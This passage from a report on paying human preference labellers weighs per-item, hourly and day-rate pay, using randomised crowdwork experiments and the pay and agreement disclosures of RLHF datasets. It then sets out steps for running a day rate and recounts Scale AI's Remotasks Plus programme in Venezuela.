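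In the pilot, the per-minute workers took 27 seconds per graph and the per-graph workers took 25, a gap of only 10%. The per-minute workers in the second round earned the same 8 cents a minute but took 35 seconds, so the difference between the rounds must have come from who took part, what they had heard about the task, or chance. Per-minute pay made people slower in both rounds, but the slowdown could easily be much smaller or larger than 62% in another group of workers.

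### Why the per-graph workers didn't just click

The effort model in the previous section predicts that per-item workers will go as fast as the interface allows when errors carry no penalty. A worker who moved to the next graph every five seconds would have earned about $24 an hour on per-graph pay, and one who spent 30 seconds drawing eight marks on every graph would have earned about $19 an hour on per-mark pay. Workers actually averaged $5.58 an hour on per-graph pay and $4.80 on per-mark pay.

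The exit survey helps explain why. Workers often stopped because of an interruption, another commitment, or reaching the limit. But a large group stopped because they weren't sure their work was good enough. One who would otherwise have continued explained, "I did not want my HIT to be rejected" (a HIT is a task on MTurk). Workers lose the pay for a rejected task, and the rejection lowers their approval rate, which other buyers use to screen workers. Some workers therefore do only a little for an unfamiliar buyer until they know how strict that buyer is. Very few said they had stopped because they had reached a target for time or earnings.

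The experiment in effect compared time-based and per-item pay among workers who already feared rejection. The accuracy gap may well be larger where labellers know nobody checks their work, and smaller where a vendor drops labellers who fail checks.

### From planets to preferences

Parts of the experiment apply well to preference labelling. Like the participants, a labeller comparing two answers has to decide when to stop looking and gets no immediate feedback on whether the judgement was right. The experiment's task was ambiguous enough that even careful people often failed.

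Extra reading helps only when there is a flaw to find, so slower work should help most when one answer has a flaw that a quick reader would miss, such as a wrong date in the fourth paragraph. Buyers also can't assume that labellers will spend the extra time on the hard items. In the planet experiment, the per-minute workers had their clearest lead in recall on the easy graphs, but the volunteers and per-mark workers found more on the hardest ones.

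Precision in marking transits also isn't comparable to label accuracy, because random marks on a planet graph rarely hit a transit, while random choices between A and B are right half the time. A five-point gain in precision therefore doesn't imply a five-point gain in label accuracy. On the invented accuracy curve in the previous section, label accuracy rises from 59% to 63% as the time per label goes from 21 to 35 seconds, but real answers may take much longer than that just to read.

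Unlike a day rate, per-minute pay rewarded the planet workers for taking longer, up to the one-hour limit. The workers were also new to the task and stopped within an hour, so the experiment can't show whether they would have stayed careful for eight hours or ten weeks. Labellers today can paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its choice, which the workers couldn't do in 2013.

### A fixed sum for five minutes

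Herbst's experiment, which produced the estimate that hourly pay cut output by about 6%, used a payment more like a day rate. Workers received a fixed sum for a fixed period, so they couldn't earn more by making the job last longer, but the period was only five minutes.

Herbst recruited 3,030 people on Prolific to type out handwritten sentences, a common way of producing training data for AI. All lived in the United States, spoke fluent English, had completed at least ten tasks and had an approval rate above 98%. They didn't learn that the job was an experiment until they had finished.

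Everyone received $1.00 for taking part. A control group of 302 also earned 3 cents for each correct sentence. The rest could choose between that piece rate and a fixed sum, which Herbst set at random between 10 cents and $1.75, equivalent to $1.20 to $21 an hour. Half of those who accepted a fixed sum below the maximum learned just before they started that it had been raised to the maximum. While they typed, workers could see how much time was left and how many correct sentences they had completed. On average, they typed 22 sentences, of which 17.8 had no errors.

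Because slow typists have more reason to choose the fixed sum, Herbst compared people by the offer they had received, which was random. The basic calculation is

effect on those who accept = (average output with the offer − average output without it) / share who accept

Herbst valued each completed sentence at 3 cents and converted the total to an hourly figure. The control group produced $8.12 an hour. People offered $10.80 or more produced $7.77, including those who refused. About 74% accepted, so the 35-cent difference implies a fall of about 47 cents among the people who took the fixed sum. Herbst's main estimate, which uses all the offers, is a fall of 51 cents, or 6.4% of average output. Its standard error is 21 cents, so the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 12%.

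The offers might have affected people in other ways. For example, someone who turned down $6 an hour might have worked harder to earn at least that much on the piece rate. Herbst looked for a cluster of workers whose earnings just reached the offer they had refused, and found none. Merely having a choice didn't seem to matter either, since people who refused very low offers produced about as much as expected from the overall pattern.

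A fall of 6.4% is small for workers who gained nothing from typing another sentence. But they knew the buyer could reject their work and damage their rating, and almost anyone can concentrate for five minutes. Herbst expects larger falls in longer jobs, because slacking off becomes more tempting as people tire.

### The fixed sum also led to more errors

The 6.4% figure counts every completed sentence, right or wrong, so it measures quantity. Herbst's registered plan for the experiment, *Asymmetric Information in Labor Contracts* (2024), named correct sentences as the main outcome and all attempted sentences as a secondary one. The 2025 paper reports only the effect on completed sentences. Herbst's November 2024 draft, which has the same title as the plan, reports the effects on both outcomes.

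In the draft, the fixed sum reduced the value of correct sentences by 86 cents an hour, with a standard error of 23 cents. This is roughly 13% of the average of about $6.40, and about twice the percentage fall in completed sentences.

One extra sentence in five minutes is worth 36 cents an hour, so these amounts mean that people on the fixed sum typed about 1.4 fewer sentences than people on the piece rate and got about 2.4 fewer right. They therefore made about one more error despite typing less. For example, a typist who would complete 22 sentences on the piece rate, 18 of them correct (82%), would complete 20.6 on the fixed sum, 15.6 of them correct (76%). This is a rough calculation from two separate estimates, and Herbst doesn't test the error rate directly. But the gap is about the same after adjusting for age, experience and other characteristics.

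The planet workers were more accurate on time-based pay, and the typists were less accurate. The tasks differ in many ways, but the most important difference is probably what workers had to do to earn the per-item pay. The planet workers earned 3.31 cents for every graph, however badly they marked it. The typists earned 3 cents only if a sentence was correct, and software checked each sentence immediately. The typists' piece rate therefore rewarded both speed and care, while their fixed sum rewarded neither.

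Most preference labelling is closer to the planet task, because nobody has an answer key for every comparison. A buyer who pays per item usually has to pay for bad labels along with good ones. But if labellers compare two computer programs and the buyer can later run both, the buyer could pay only for correct choices.

Even then, the typing result may not carry over to preference labels. Herbst's piece rate worked well partly because a typist who hits random keys gets no sentences right and so earns nothing from it. But a labeller who guesses still gets paid for half the comparisons, which is why refusing to pay for wrong labels wasn't enough in the effort model.

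### Who took the fixed sum

Lower offers attracted slower typists in Herbst's experiment. Among workers who were paid $21 an hour after the surprise raises, those who had first accepted $3 or less produced output worth $5.65 an hour, 24% less than the $7.47 produced by those who had first accepted $10.80 or more.

People who turned down fixed offers were faster still. Those who refused $10.80 or more did work worth $8.86 an hour at the piece rate. Overall, raising the offer by 10% attracted an additional worker whose output was higher by 1.6% of the average. Adjusting for age, sex, employment and the number of tasks already completed barely changed the pattern, so a buyer couldn't have avoided the problem by screening profiles.

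These results count sentences, so they don't show whether a low day rate attracts careless labellers or only slow ones.

The 6.4% fall also applies only to people who chose the fixed sum. If a buyer moves all its per-item labellers to a day rate, some of them will be people who would have refused it. Herbst's estimates suggest that, among workers who needed an above-average offer to accept a fixed wage, those who most preferred the piece rate reduced their output most when paid the fixed wage. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest a forced switch could reduce output more than a voluntary one.

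Herbst estimates that 61% of workers would accept a fixed hourly wage below the value of what they would produce on the piece rate. Some may dislike uncertain earnings, and others may underestimate how fast they type. Either way, a buyer offering a day rate may not have to match what every labeller could earn per item.

### More money and bigger batches

Paying more without changing the payment method may not improve quality. In two experiments on MTurk, Mason and Watts (2009) found that higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. They attribute this to anchoring, the habit of judging a value by the first number one sees. Workers who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so the extra money didn't motivate them. Herbst's raises had no detectable effect on output, even though some workers learned just before starting that their fixed pay had risen from $1.20 to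 $21 an hour.

Changing pay partway through a session may affect quality more than the level of pay does. Mao and colleagues report that in a 2013 experiment by Yin, Chen and Sun, the size of a performance payment didn't affect quality by itself, but raising it during a session improved the work and cutting it made the work worse. A buyer who moves labellers to a day rate and changes their effective hourly wage at the same time could therefore mistake the effect of the raise or cut for an effect of the day rate.

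Mason and Watts also found that a "quota" system, in which workers earned money only after completing a whole bundle of tasks, produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate. For preference labels, that would mean paying $5 for ten comparisons and nothing for nine, instead of 50 cents for each one. This is still per-item pay with a larger item, and a labeller who finishes the bundle sooner still earns more per hour. The result may help a buyer who has already decided to pay per item, but it isn't evidence about day rates, including those that require a minimum number of items.

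### The case from windscreens

The best-known result in favour of piece rates comes from Edward Lazear's (2000) study of Safelite, an American company that fits car windscreens. Lazear compared output before and after the company moved its fitters from hourly wages to piece rates. According to Mao and colleagues, productivity rose by 44% and the workers earned more. Herbst notes that output rose among both existing and newly hired workers.

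The 44% gain at Safelite is far larger than the 6.4% difference in the typing experiment, but the two figures measure different things. Herbst's estimate removes the effect of who chose each kind of pay. Safelite's gain covers the whole company, so it includes the effect of any change in who joined and who left. Lazear also studied a change the company had chosen to make, and workers were not randomly assigned to different kinds of pay.

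Safelite also had a policy that discouraged fitters from sacrificing quality for speed. A customer may also notice a badly fitted windscreen and bring the car back, and the company can look up who fitted it. Careless preference labels are harder to catch because they go into a training set with thousands of others, and the people who later use the AI model can't trace a bad answer back to the labeller who skimmed.

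## How builders of preference datasets have paid, and what their agreement rates show

Dataset builders have paid labellers both by the hour and per item, and some have published how often their labellers agreed with a reference. OpenAI paid by the hour and reported 77% agreement on part of its data. Researchers at Stanford and the University of Toronto paid per comparison and reported 66%. Anthropic used both payment methods and reported about 63%. The tasks, workers and ways of measuring agreement differed, so these figures can't show how much the pay mattered, even though they seem to favour hourly pay.

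All three projects date from 2020 to 2023, but they remain useful because the researchers described how they hired, checked and paid annotators.

### OpenAI's hourly labellers (2020)

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI collected about 65,000 comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts. OpenAI paid labellers by the hour rather than per comparison.

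The researchers supervised these waged labellers closely. Labellers began with paid training on a shared set of summaries, during which they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. After that, 10–20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, so that the researchers could compare labellers. They also ran a chat room, held office hours and fired the lowest performers.

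Two of these details make it harder to draw conclusions about hourly pay. Labellers had to meet a speed requirement, at least during training, so they couldn't take as long as they liked. They also had to write down what they thought each summary meant before they saw the original post, which required them to read the summaries with some care however they were paid.

On one subset of the comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The standard errors are two and four points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The labellers seem to have done about as well as the researchers. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that labellers and researchers agreed 73% of the time across the training data as a whole, a fairer figure to compare with those from other datasets.

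Agreement within the project also varied, from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries from the same trained model, and the easiest were between a weaker model's summary and one written by the post's author. The researchers' agreement with each other ranged from about 65% to 80% depending on difficulty, which probably explains much of the labellers' spread too. All these labellers earned an hourly wage, yet their 20-point range is wider than the 14-point gap between OpenAI's 77% and Anthropic's 63%.

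### Anthropic's mixed workforce (2022)

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues used MTurk workers, whom they paid per task, and Upwork freelancers, whom they could easily pay by the hour. They found it easier to encourage very high-quality work on Upwork, but the MTurk workers produced data much faster and supplied about 80% of it.

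This is the most direct comment on pay from any large preference-labelling project, but it is an impression, and it concerns more than the labels. Workers held whole conversations with a model, writing their own requests and picking the better of two replies at each turn. Bai and colleagues judged workers mainly by how varied and sophisticated their conversations were, assuming that people who wrote well would also choose well. Hourly pay may have made the conversations more interesting without making the choices between replies more accurate.

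Bai and colleagues didn't screen workers on the accuracy of their labels. They later found that workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time. This is an average across the workforce, so it doesn't show whether the hourly workers did better. It also comes from only about 320 comparisons, so the margin of error is roughly five points either way, and they suspected that the sample was unrepresentative.

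Some of the disagreement between Anthropic's workers and its researchers came from the project's design. OpenAI trained its labellers to judge summaries as its researchers did, but Anthropic largely let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, so a careful worker could disagree with a researcher by valuing different things. However, Anthropic left the weakest preferences out of its dataset, which should have made agreement easier.

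Some of the workers' disagreement was probably random. Anthropic's largest preference model, trained on the workers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. This could happen if individual mistakes partly cancelled out over many thousands of labels.

Anthropic also ran into a problem with paying per task. Some of its models took longer to reply, so workers earned less per hour when talking to them. The workers pointed this out, and the researchers raised the pay per task.

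### AlpacaFarm's 25 cents a pair (2023)

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid MTurk workers $0.25 for each pair of answers they compared, aiming for $15 an hour. The researchers expected a comparison to take no more than a minute on average. The median worker earned $21 an hour, which works out at about 43 seconds per pair. The pilot of the planet experiment overshot its target wage in the same way.

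Annotators may have read both answers in full in 43 seconds. The model's outputs averaged about 280 characters, so a typical pair ran to perhaps 100 words, which most adults can read in under half a minute.

The researchers also screened workers more strictly than Anthropic had. They gave 34 people a paid test of questions on which most of the researchers had agreed, and kept the 16 who matched those answers more than 70% of the time. During the project they dropped one more, who agreed with the language model GPT-4 only about half the time, no better than chance.

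One worker's choice matched the majority vote of three others 66% of the time. Workers preferred the longer answer in 62% of pairs, and an answer containing a list 69% of the time. They were paid 25 cents a pair and may have chosen this way because they were rushing, but the longer answers may also have been better. The language models that Dubois and colleagues used to imitate human labellers had no pay incentive to rush, and they preferred longer answers 64% of the time and answers with lists 63% of the time.

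### Why the three rates can't be ranked

| | OpenAI, 2020 | Anthropic, 2022 | AlpacaFarm, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Hourly | Per task on MTurk, hourly on Upwork | $0.25 per pair |
| Task | Compare two summaries of a post | Chat with a model and pick the better reply | Compare two short answers |
| Main basis for keeping workers | Speed and agreement with researchers | Quality of their conversations | Agreement with researchers |
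| Reference for agreement | A researcher's choice | A researcher's choice | Majority vote of three other workers |
| Agreement | 77% on one subset, about 73% overall | About 63% | 66% |

Any row of the table could explain a gap of several points. The choice of reference is the easiest to work through. Suppose again that each labeller finds the better answer 80% of the time and makes mistakes independently. The same labeller, doing the same work, would agree with one colleague on 68% of items, with the majority vote of three colleagues on 74%, and with a perfect answer key on 80%.

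If AlpacaFarm's workers were equally skilled and made independent mistakes, 66% agreement with a majority of three implies that any two of them agreed on roughly 62% to 66% of pairs. OpenAI's hourly labellers agreed with each other more often, 72% of the time in the training data, but OpenAI had also trained them for longer and given them regular feedback, and they judged only one kind of text.

Crediting hourly pay with OpenAI's higher agreement rate means assuming that none of this mattered. The randomised experiments in the previous section are better evidence of the effect of pay, even though their workers weren't labelling preferences.

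### How procedure changes the figure

Discussion alone can raise agreement by more than 20 points. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on long research reports, annotators first ranked the reports independently and agreed 63% of the time. After they discussed the cases where their rankings differed, agreement rose to about 85%. OpenAI's researchers agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. Discussion may correct mistakes, but the less confident person may also give way, so agreement measured afterward can't show how carefully anyone worked alone.

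Filtering can have an even larger effect. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had three to five people label each comparison on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Agreement on the raw labels was 0.489, measured with a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones.

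The researchers then kept only the three most similar labels for each comparison and dropped comparisons where even those three were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. It reached 0.878 once they also removed comparisons whose labels averaged close to zero.

If four people give the labels −2, 1, 2 and 2, the procedure keeps 1, 2 and 2, and the comparison looks unanimous even though one person in four chose the other response. Dropping the −2 may well produce better training data, since it could be a mistake. But 0.878 describes only the labels that were kept, so a buyer who wants to know how well a pay scheme works needs the 0.489 figure.

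Researchers can also keep only the clearest choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on comparisons where participants had called one answer "much better", because the "slightly better" choices were less consistent.

The vendor can affect the labels too. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's next dataset, which has more than 40,000 comparisons and a kappa of 0.890 after similar filtering. Scale AI managed the annotators for general, scientific and coding questions, and Translated managed those for multilingual questions. Scale AI's annotators tended to call one response clearly better, while Translated's more often said "slightly better". The researchers suggest that the vendors may have trained people differently, or that the multilingual questions differed in difficulty. A buyer who changes vendor and pay scheme together could easily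 mistake such a difference for an effect of pay.

### The same reasons for opposite choices

Dataset builders sometimes explain why they chose a pay scheme, but the explanation may only be a guess. Two papers that share three authors illustrate this, although neither concerns preference labels.

For *When Reviewers Lock Horn*, Kumar, Ghosal and Ekbal (2023) had six doctoral students look for contradictions between peer reviews of the same scientific paper. They paid the students by the hour rather than per pair of reviews. They explained that the time needed depends on how complex and technical the reviews are and how well the annotator knows the topic, so paying per pair could have harmed quality.

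A year later, in *Can Large Language Models Unlock Novel Scientific Research Ideas?*, Kumar, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) had two doctoral students mark the ideas for future research in scientific papers, and this time paid them per paper. The researchers again pointed to complexity, technical terms and familiarity with the subject, but concluded that paying for time could have harmed quality.

The second explanation also contains a contradiction, because it describes the pay as "based on the hours they worked". The researchers may have based the fee per paper on the hours they expected each one to take, or they may have introduced a mistake when adapting the earlier passage.

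Their reasoning fits the first choice much better, because a flat fee gives annotators a reason to rush the harder papers. Per-item pay could still be defended, for example because hourly workers might work slowly, but that is mainly an argument about cost.

Neither team tested its claim. The hourly annotators reached a kappa of 0.62 and the per-paper annotators 0.94, but the difference isn't good evidence for per-item pay, because the hourly annotators had the harder task. They had to decide whether two reviewers contradicted each other, while the per-paper annotators looked for plans that authors often announce with a phrase such as "in future work". Experts settled the difficult cases in the hourly project. In the per-paper project, the researchers removed papers that caused conflict or confusion, which may have raised the kappa.

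### What datasets from 2025 and 2026 disclose

Recent papers often give an hourly rate, but that doesn't always mean annotators were paid by the hour. AlpacaFarm's main text gives a median hourly rate of $21, and only the appendix shows that workers earned 25 cents a pair. The payment method in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar language models' answers are, is also unclear. Annotators earned an average of $15 an hour and worked in sessions of 20 comparisons. The researchers could have paid them for their time or a fixed fee per session, which would have rewarded speed.

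*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes how annotators were paid for Meta's Community Alignment dataset. A labelling platform hired 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They earned $28 to $90 an hour, at rates fixed in advance based on their education and country. They made 233,319 comparisons, each time choosing the best of four responses.

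Those details establish the unit of pay but not the price of a label, which also depends on how fast annotators work. At a hypothetical 20 comparisons an hour, each label would cost between $1.40 and $4.50. The range of wages also means one annotator could earn three times as much as another for the same task.

Agreement would be a poor measure of quality for this dataset anyway, because Zhang and colleagues wanted to record disagreement. Their separate survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries had found that people differ widely in the values they want a chatbot's answers to reflect. They therefore prompted a model to write responses that reflected different values, so that people with different views would choose differently. Even careful annotators may often disagree on such material. To control quality, the researchers relied on training, attention tests and human checks of the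 reasons annotators gave for their choices. *Artificial Hivemind* raises the same issue about agreement, since it collected 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs to see how opinions were spread.

Specialists working on the same dataset can have quite different pay arrangements. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compares two ways of judging the quality of legal work. The data company Snorkel AI recruited some of its annotators and typically paid them $100 to $150 an hour, depending on seniority and field. Others took part through their law firms' pro bono programmes and received no extra pay.

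Other disclosures are too vague to use. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 university students compared AI-written answers with real ones from discussion sites for "a fair hourly rate consistent with local norms", which gives the unit but not the amount. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues call Scale AI's pay fair and competitive and list what it depends on, such as skills and local living costs. They give neither an amount nor a unit, so a reader can't tell whether annotators lost money by slowing down.

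The closest recent example to a day rate comes from *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools. Full-time interns and employees annotated the data during normal working hours, so the researchers considered an hourly rate "not applicable". A buyer would still need an hourly rate to compare costs, and could calculate it from the salary and contracted hours.

In one check, two *RideWay* annotators agreed on 18 of 23 pairs, or 78.3%. That is close to OpenAI's 77%, but with so few pairs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from just under 60% to about 90%. The raw percentages also aren't directly comparable, because the reported kappa of 0.658 implies that the annotators would have agreed on about 36% of pairs by chance, compared with 50% when choosing between two equally popular answers. *RideWay* isn't a preference dataset, so its agreement rate is weak evidence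 of how salaried staff would judge two chatbot answers.

The fullest account of per-item pay comes from outside preference labelling. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a collection of exam questions in many languages, offered contributors either money or co-authorship. The pay was $0.50 per question-and-answer pair for contributors who supplied 300 to 500 pairs, and rose in steps to $0.70 for those who supplied 1,201 to 2,000. Contributors earned another $0.05 per question for exams whose questions had to be extracted manually, and 5% or 10% more for covering a wider range of subjects.

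The higher rate for contributing more than 500 questions appears to apply to all of them, so someone with 500 questions would earn $250 and someone with 501 would earn $300.60. That extra question is worth about $50, which gives contributors just short of the threshold a strong reason to add a poor one. Beyond 2,000 questions, the rate falls to $50 per extra thousand, or five cents each, so contributors have little reason to continue.

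## Setting up a day rate and recognising when it fails

A day rate helps only if labellers can spend extra time on a hard comparison without risking their pay or their job. Buyers often prevent this by timing each task, not paying for training and waiting time, or dropping the slowest labellers. Scale AI made similar mistakes when it paid Venezuelan workers by the hour in 2020 and 2021. No one seems to have tested a full set-up procedure on preference labellers, so the steps below are based on the experiments already described, hourly workers' accounts and arithmetic.

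### What the vendors recommend

Two vendors that advise buyers to pay by the hour, Mercor and micro1, earn more when labellers work longer. Mercor, which takes a percentage of labellers' earnings, argues that saving 10% per item is trivial compared with the cost of retraining a model because of bad data. It concedes that hourly billing can tempt vendors to recommend people who are more qualified and more expensive than the job requires. micro1, which bills clients for total hours worked, argues that per-task pay discourages labellers from asking questions or rereading the instructions.

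Pareto, another vendor, recommends per-task pay in *Should You Pay Per Task or By Hour?* Pareto surveyed "expert workers", such as PhD holders and language specialists, and reports that they strongly prefer per-task pay because an hourly rate doesn't reward their speed. It doesn't say how many people it asked, but the result is plausible because Herbst's fastest typists also turned down fixed pay. The survey helps predict who would refuse a day rate, but not whose labels would be better. Pareto also recruits these experts, so it has a reason to favour terms they like.

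The vendors disagree less about new projects. Pareto accepts that hourly pay works better while labellers are learning, or when tasks are complex and keep changing. Both conditions are common in the first weeks of preference labelling. None of the three vendors offers data on label quality under the two schemes or discusses day rates specifically.

### Step 1: Time a pilot

The pilot should use real comparisons and the kind of people the buyer plans to hire. The buyer should pay them for their time and set no speed target, because a per-item pilot would mostly measure how fast people work when they rush. Six labellers working for two days after training would give a usable first estimate. Only the second day's times should count, since people speed up as they get used to the instructions.

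Suppose each comparison is about 300 words long. The typical labeller in the pilot takes 90 seconds, the fastest takes 73 and the slowest takes 117. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, reading takes 75 seconds, which leaves the typical labeller 15 seconds to decide. If the pilot had produced a typical time of 40 seconds, most labellers would have been skimming, and the buyer shouldn't plan a working day around that pace.

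Estimating how long the task takes without a pilot is cheaper but unreliable. Salminen, Kamel and colleagues (2022) studied crowdworkers who received a flat fee based on estimated completion time. About 76% earned more than the intended hourly wage and 24% earned less. A day rate protects labellers' pay from such errors, but the buyer would still expect the wrong amount of work.

### Step 2: Set the rate from an hourly wage

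The buyer chooses a target hourly wage and multiplies it by all the hours required of the labeller that day. At $20 an hour, an eight-hour day pays $160.

AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a worker whose employer didn't pay him for some of those hours. John, an AI trainer in Britain on $15 an hour, did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training over three months. Across all those hours he averaged $11.25 an hour, which was below the minimum wage, even without counting his reduced rates for overtime and some extra tasks.

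The wages that suitable annotators could earn elsewhere are a better guide to the right wage for ordinary comparisons than job adverts are. Offering less may attract slower workers, as it did in Herbst's experiment, while offering much more may not make annotators more careful. AITraining.jobs calculated a median of $50 from 3,262 advertised rates, but many of those were for specialist jobs. The US data workers surveyed by Communications Workers of America reported a median of $15.

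Hourly pay suits people who can't commit to a whole day, which is a clear advantage over a day rate. Many of the union's respondents valued flexible hours because of illness, disability or caring for relatives. A buyer can keep much of this flexibility by offering half-days at $80. Half-days also let a tired labeller go home at lunchtime without losing the morning's pay.

### Step 3: Define the paid day

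In this example, the eight paid hours include an hour of breaks and half an hour for instructions, questions and feedback. That leaves six and a half hours, or 23,400 seconds, for labelling. The typical labeller takes 90 seconds per comparison and so completes 260 in a day.

The buyer should also pay for initial training and for any test that decides who gets the job. In the union's survey, 26% of workers said they weren't paid for training and 53% said they weren't paid for qualification tests. But Mercor's advert *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, for work at $50 to $60 an hour, includes a short paid assessment.

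Waiting time matters more for label quality. Two thirds of the union's respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% of respondents were paid for that time. Paying only for active work is cheaper, and Mercor tells its contractors to stop the timer whenever they pause. But when work is scarce, the labellers who grab tasks fastest get the most paid hours. On Katya's second Mercor project, where everyone was paid hourly, managers announced new tasks in a chat channel, and all the labellers dropped what they were doing and worked as fast as they could until the tasks ran out. Labellers have no reason to rush like this if the buyer pays for the whole day, including the hours when it has no items for them.

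A fixed working day can create a legal problem. Mercor recommends hiring labellers as independent contractors, but notes that contractors set their own schedules and that employees in the United States are entitled to minimum wage and overtime pay. A buyer that sets the hours and supervises the work closely may be treating contractors as employees, so it should check the local rules before advertising the job.

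### Step 4: Assign the items at random

Each labeller should receive their own randomly drawn list of comparisons for the day. Labellers on a day rate don't lose money by doing a hard comparison, but they may still avoid it if they think the buyer is watching their output.

Random lists also make labellers easier to compare. Suppose the time needed varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 60 seconds. Luck then changes the total time for 260 items by about

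60 × √260 ≈ 970 seconds

That is 16 minutes, or about 11 comparisons. So if a labeller finishes 60 fewer comparisons than their colleagues, being given a harder list by chance can't explain the gap. The order within each list should be random too, or the buyer may mistake the effect of a run of hard items in the afternoon for tiredness.

The best argument against random assignment is that some items need expertise. Android Authority reports that Google's contractors once had instructions to skip prompts that required coding or maths skills they lacked. According to Communications Workers of America, Google changed this policy in late 2024 and encouraged raters to judge the parts they understood. Under the new policy, a labeller who can't follow either of two proofs will probably choose the one with the clearer layout.

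A buyer can instead sort the items by subject and assign each one at random to someone who knows that subject. Labellers should still be able to skip an item if they give a reason, and the buyer should pass skipped items to someone else, because dropping them would remove the hardest comparisons from the dataset.

### Step 5: Expect a range of output

The pilot times of 73 to 117 seconds work out to roughly 200 to 320 comparisons a day. The buyer can tell labellers that it expects their daily count, averaged over a week, to fall in this range and that it will talk to anyone outside it. A labeller who averages 180 may be struggling or idle, while one who averages 350 spends 67 seconds on each comparison, less than the reading alone should take. If supervisors question fast labellers as well as slow ones, labellers have less reason to think the buyer mainly wants speed.

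A hard quota makes costs and delivery dates more predictable, but it brings back the pressure to rush. About half of the careful labellers in the pilot would have missed a quota of 260.

micro1 suggests checking each labeller's hours against the project average. This can reveal someone who is far slower than everyone else, but it becomes harmful if the buyer keeps dropping the slowest people. The average then speeds up, and someone who was previously acceptable becomes the next outlier. One contractor on Google projects told Communications Workers of America how stressful it was not to know whether they were in "the middle of the pack". A range based on the pilot doesn't shift in this way. The buyer should change it only after timing a new pilot, for example because the answers have become longer.

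Pareto criticises another way of controlling speed, in which the buyer releases ten images an hour and an expert who finishes them in 30 minutes has to wait. It suggests setting an expected time for each batch instead. If 1,000 images should take 40 hours, an expert who needs only 20 still gets 40 hours' pay, which makes this a form of per-item pay.

### Step 6: Give feedback

Only 14% of the union's respondents said their employer had made it completely clear what standards they had to meet to keep the job, and 36% called the standards very unclear. Some never learned why a task had failed. A buyer can use the paid half hour to go through a few checked comparisons with each labeller, daily in the first week and weekly after that.

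Too much feedback teaches labellers to predict the buyer's taste. That suited OpenAI's summary project, but it would spoil a dataset meant to record the labellers' own preferences. For such a dataset, supervisors should correct only clear mistakes, such as overlooking a wrong date, and not matters of taste.

Labellers also need a way to appeal, because the checker may be wrong. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business said that a reviewer with no such expertise had marked them down. Managers often preferred workers to raise their average by completing more tasks rather than appeal, because appeals took effort.

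If several labellers make the same mistake, the buyer should check the instructions first. One fact-checker in the union's survey guessed that bad instructions caused 75% of poor work, and complained of three or four revisions in a row. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2025), in *Better pay, clearer guidance*, also argue that clearer instructions can make annotators more accurate and the task easier.

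### Step 7: State what ends the contract

According to Mercor's *Generalist* advert, projects can end early "depending on needs and performance". This flexibility helps the buyer when a developer can cancel at any time, but labellers can't tell from the wording what standard they have to meet. In the union's survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay while suspended.

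Better terms would state the minimum accuracy, require a warning before termination, and list the offences that end the contract immediately, such as secretly using a chatbot. They would also require notice, perhaps two paid days, if the buyer stops the project for its own reasons.

The accuracy rule should pool checks from several days. Suppose the buyer checks 20 labels a day against trusted answers and dismisses anyone who scores below 70% on any day. A good labeller with a true accuracy of 80% has a 9% chance of failing each day, so the rule would dismiss about 60% of such labellers within ten working days. If the buyer instead pools all 200 checks from the ten days, a labeller with 80% accuracy almost never scores below 70%, while one with 60% accuracy almost always does.

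### Remotasks Plus

The best-documented case of a data company moving to pay by time went badly for the workers, and it isn't clear that the labels improved. Pay on Scale AI's Remotasks platform depended on speed and accuracy. In early 2020 the company invited Venezuelans to join Remotasks Plus, a new programme that promised minimum hourly wages, bonuses and more training. According to MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022), Scale AI saw Venezuela as a base for its most labour-intensive work on lidar, the laser scans that self-driving cars use. The case therefore concerns image and sensor data, not preference labels.

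Venezuelan data workers were in no position to turn down a bad contract. The country's economy had collapsed, and the pandemic began within a month of the launch. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) reports that platform work was the main source of income for three quarters of them.

In *How do platforms pay data workers?*, Posada, Quijano and Tubaro interviewed former workers and analysed a dataset from Remotasks covering every participant's hours, quality scores, bonuses and payments from March 2020 to April 2021. The workforce grew steadily through 2020, and many people came to rely on the programme as their main income. A few workers did most of the work. The researchers found that the company's rules for awarding bonuses, imposing penalties and adding hours were often unclear.

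In later work on the programme, the researchers found that bonuses were only weakly correlated with performance and that the measures of quality were unreliable. Either problem alone would have spoiled the incentive, because workers can't aim for a bonus that doesn't depend on their results, and a bonus based on an unreliable score mostly rewards luck.

Workers also had trouble getting paid for their time. Many told MIT Technology Review that Remotasks undercounted their hours. A few months after the launch, the company stopped paying for anything beyond 60 hours a week, so someone who worked 70 hours lost a seventh of their wage. The platform sometimes crashed, and workers faced penalties for tasks left unfinished as a result. They also ran a greater risk of suspension for being too slow or imprecise, so hourly pay didn't let them spend longer on each task.

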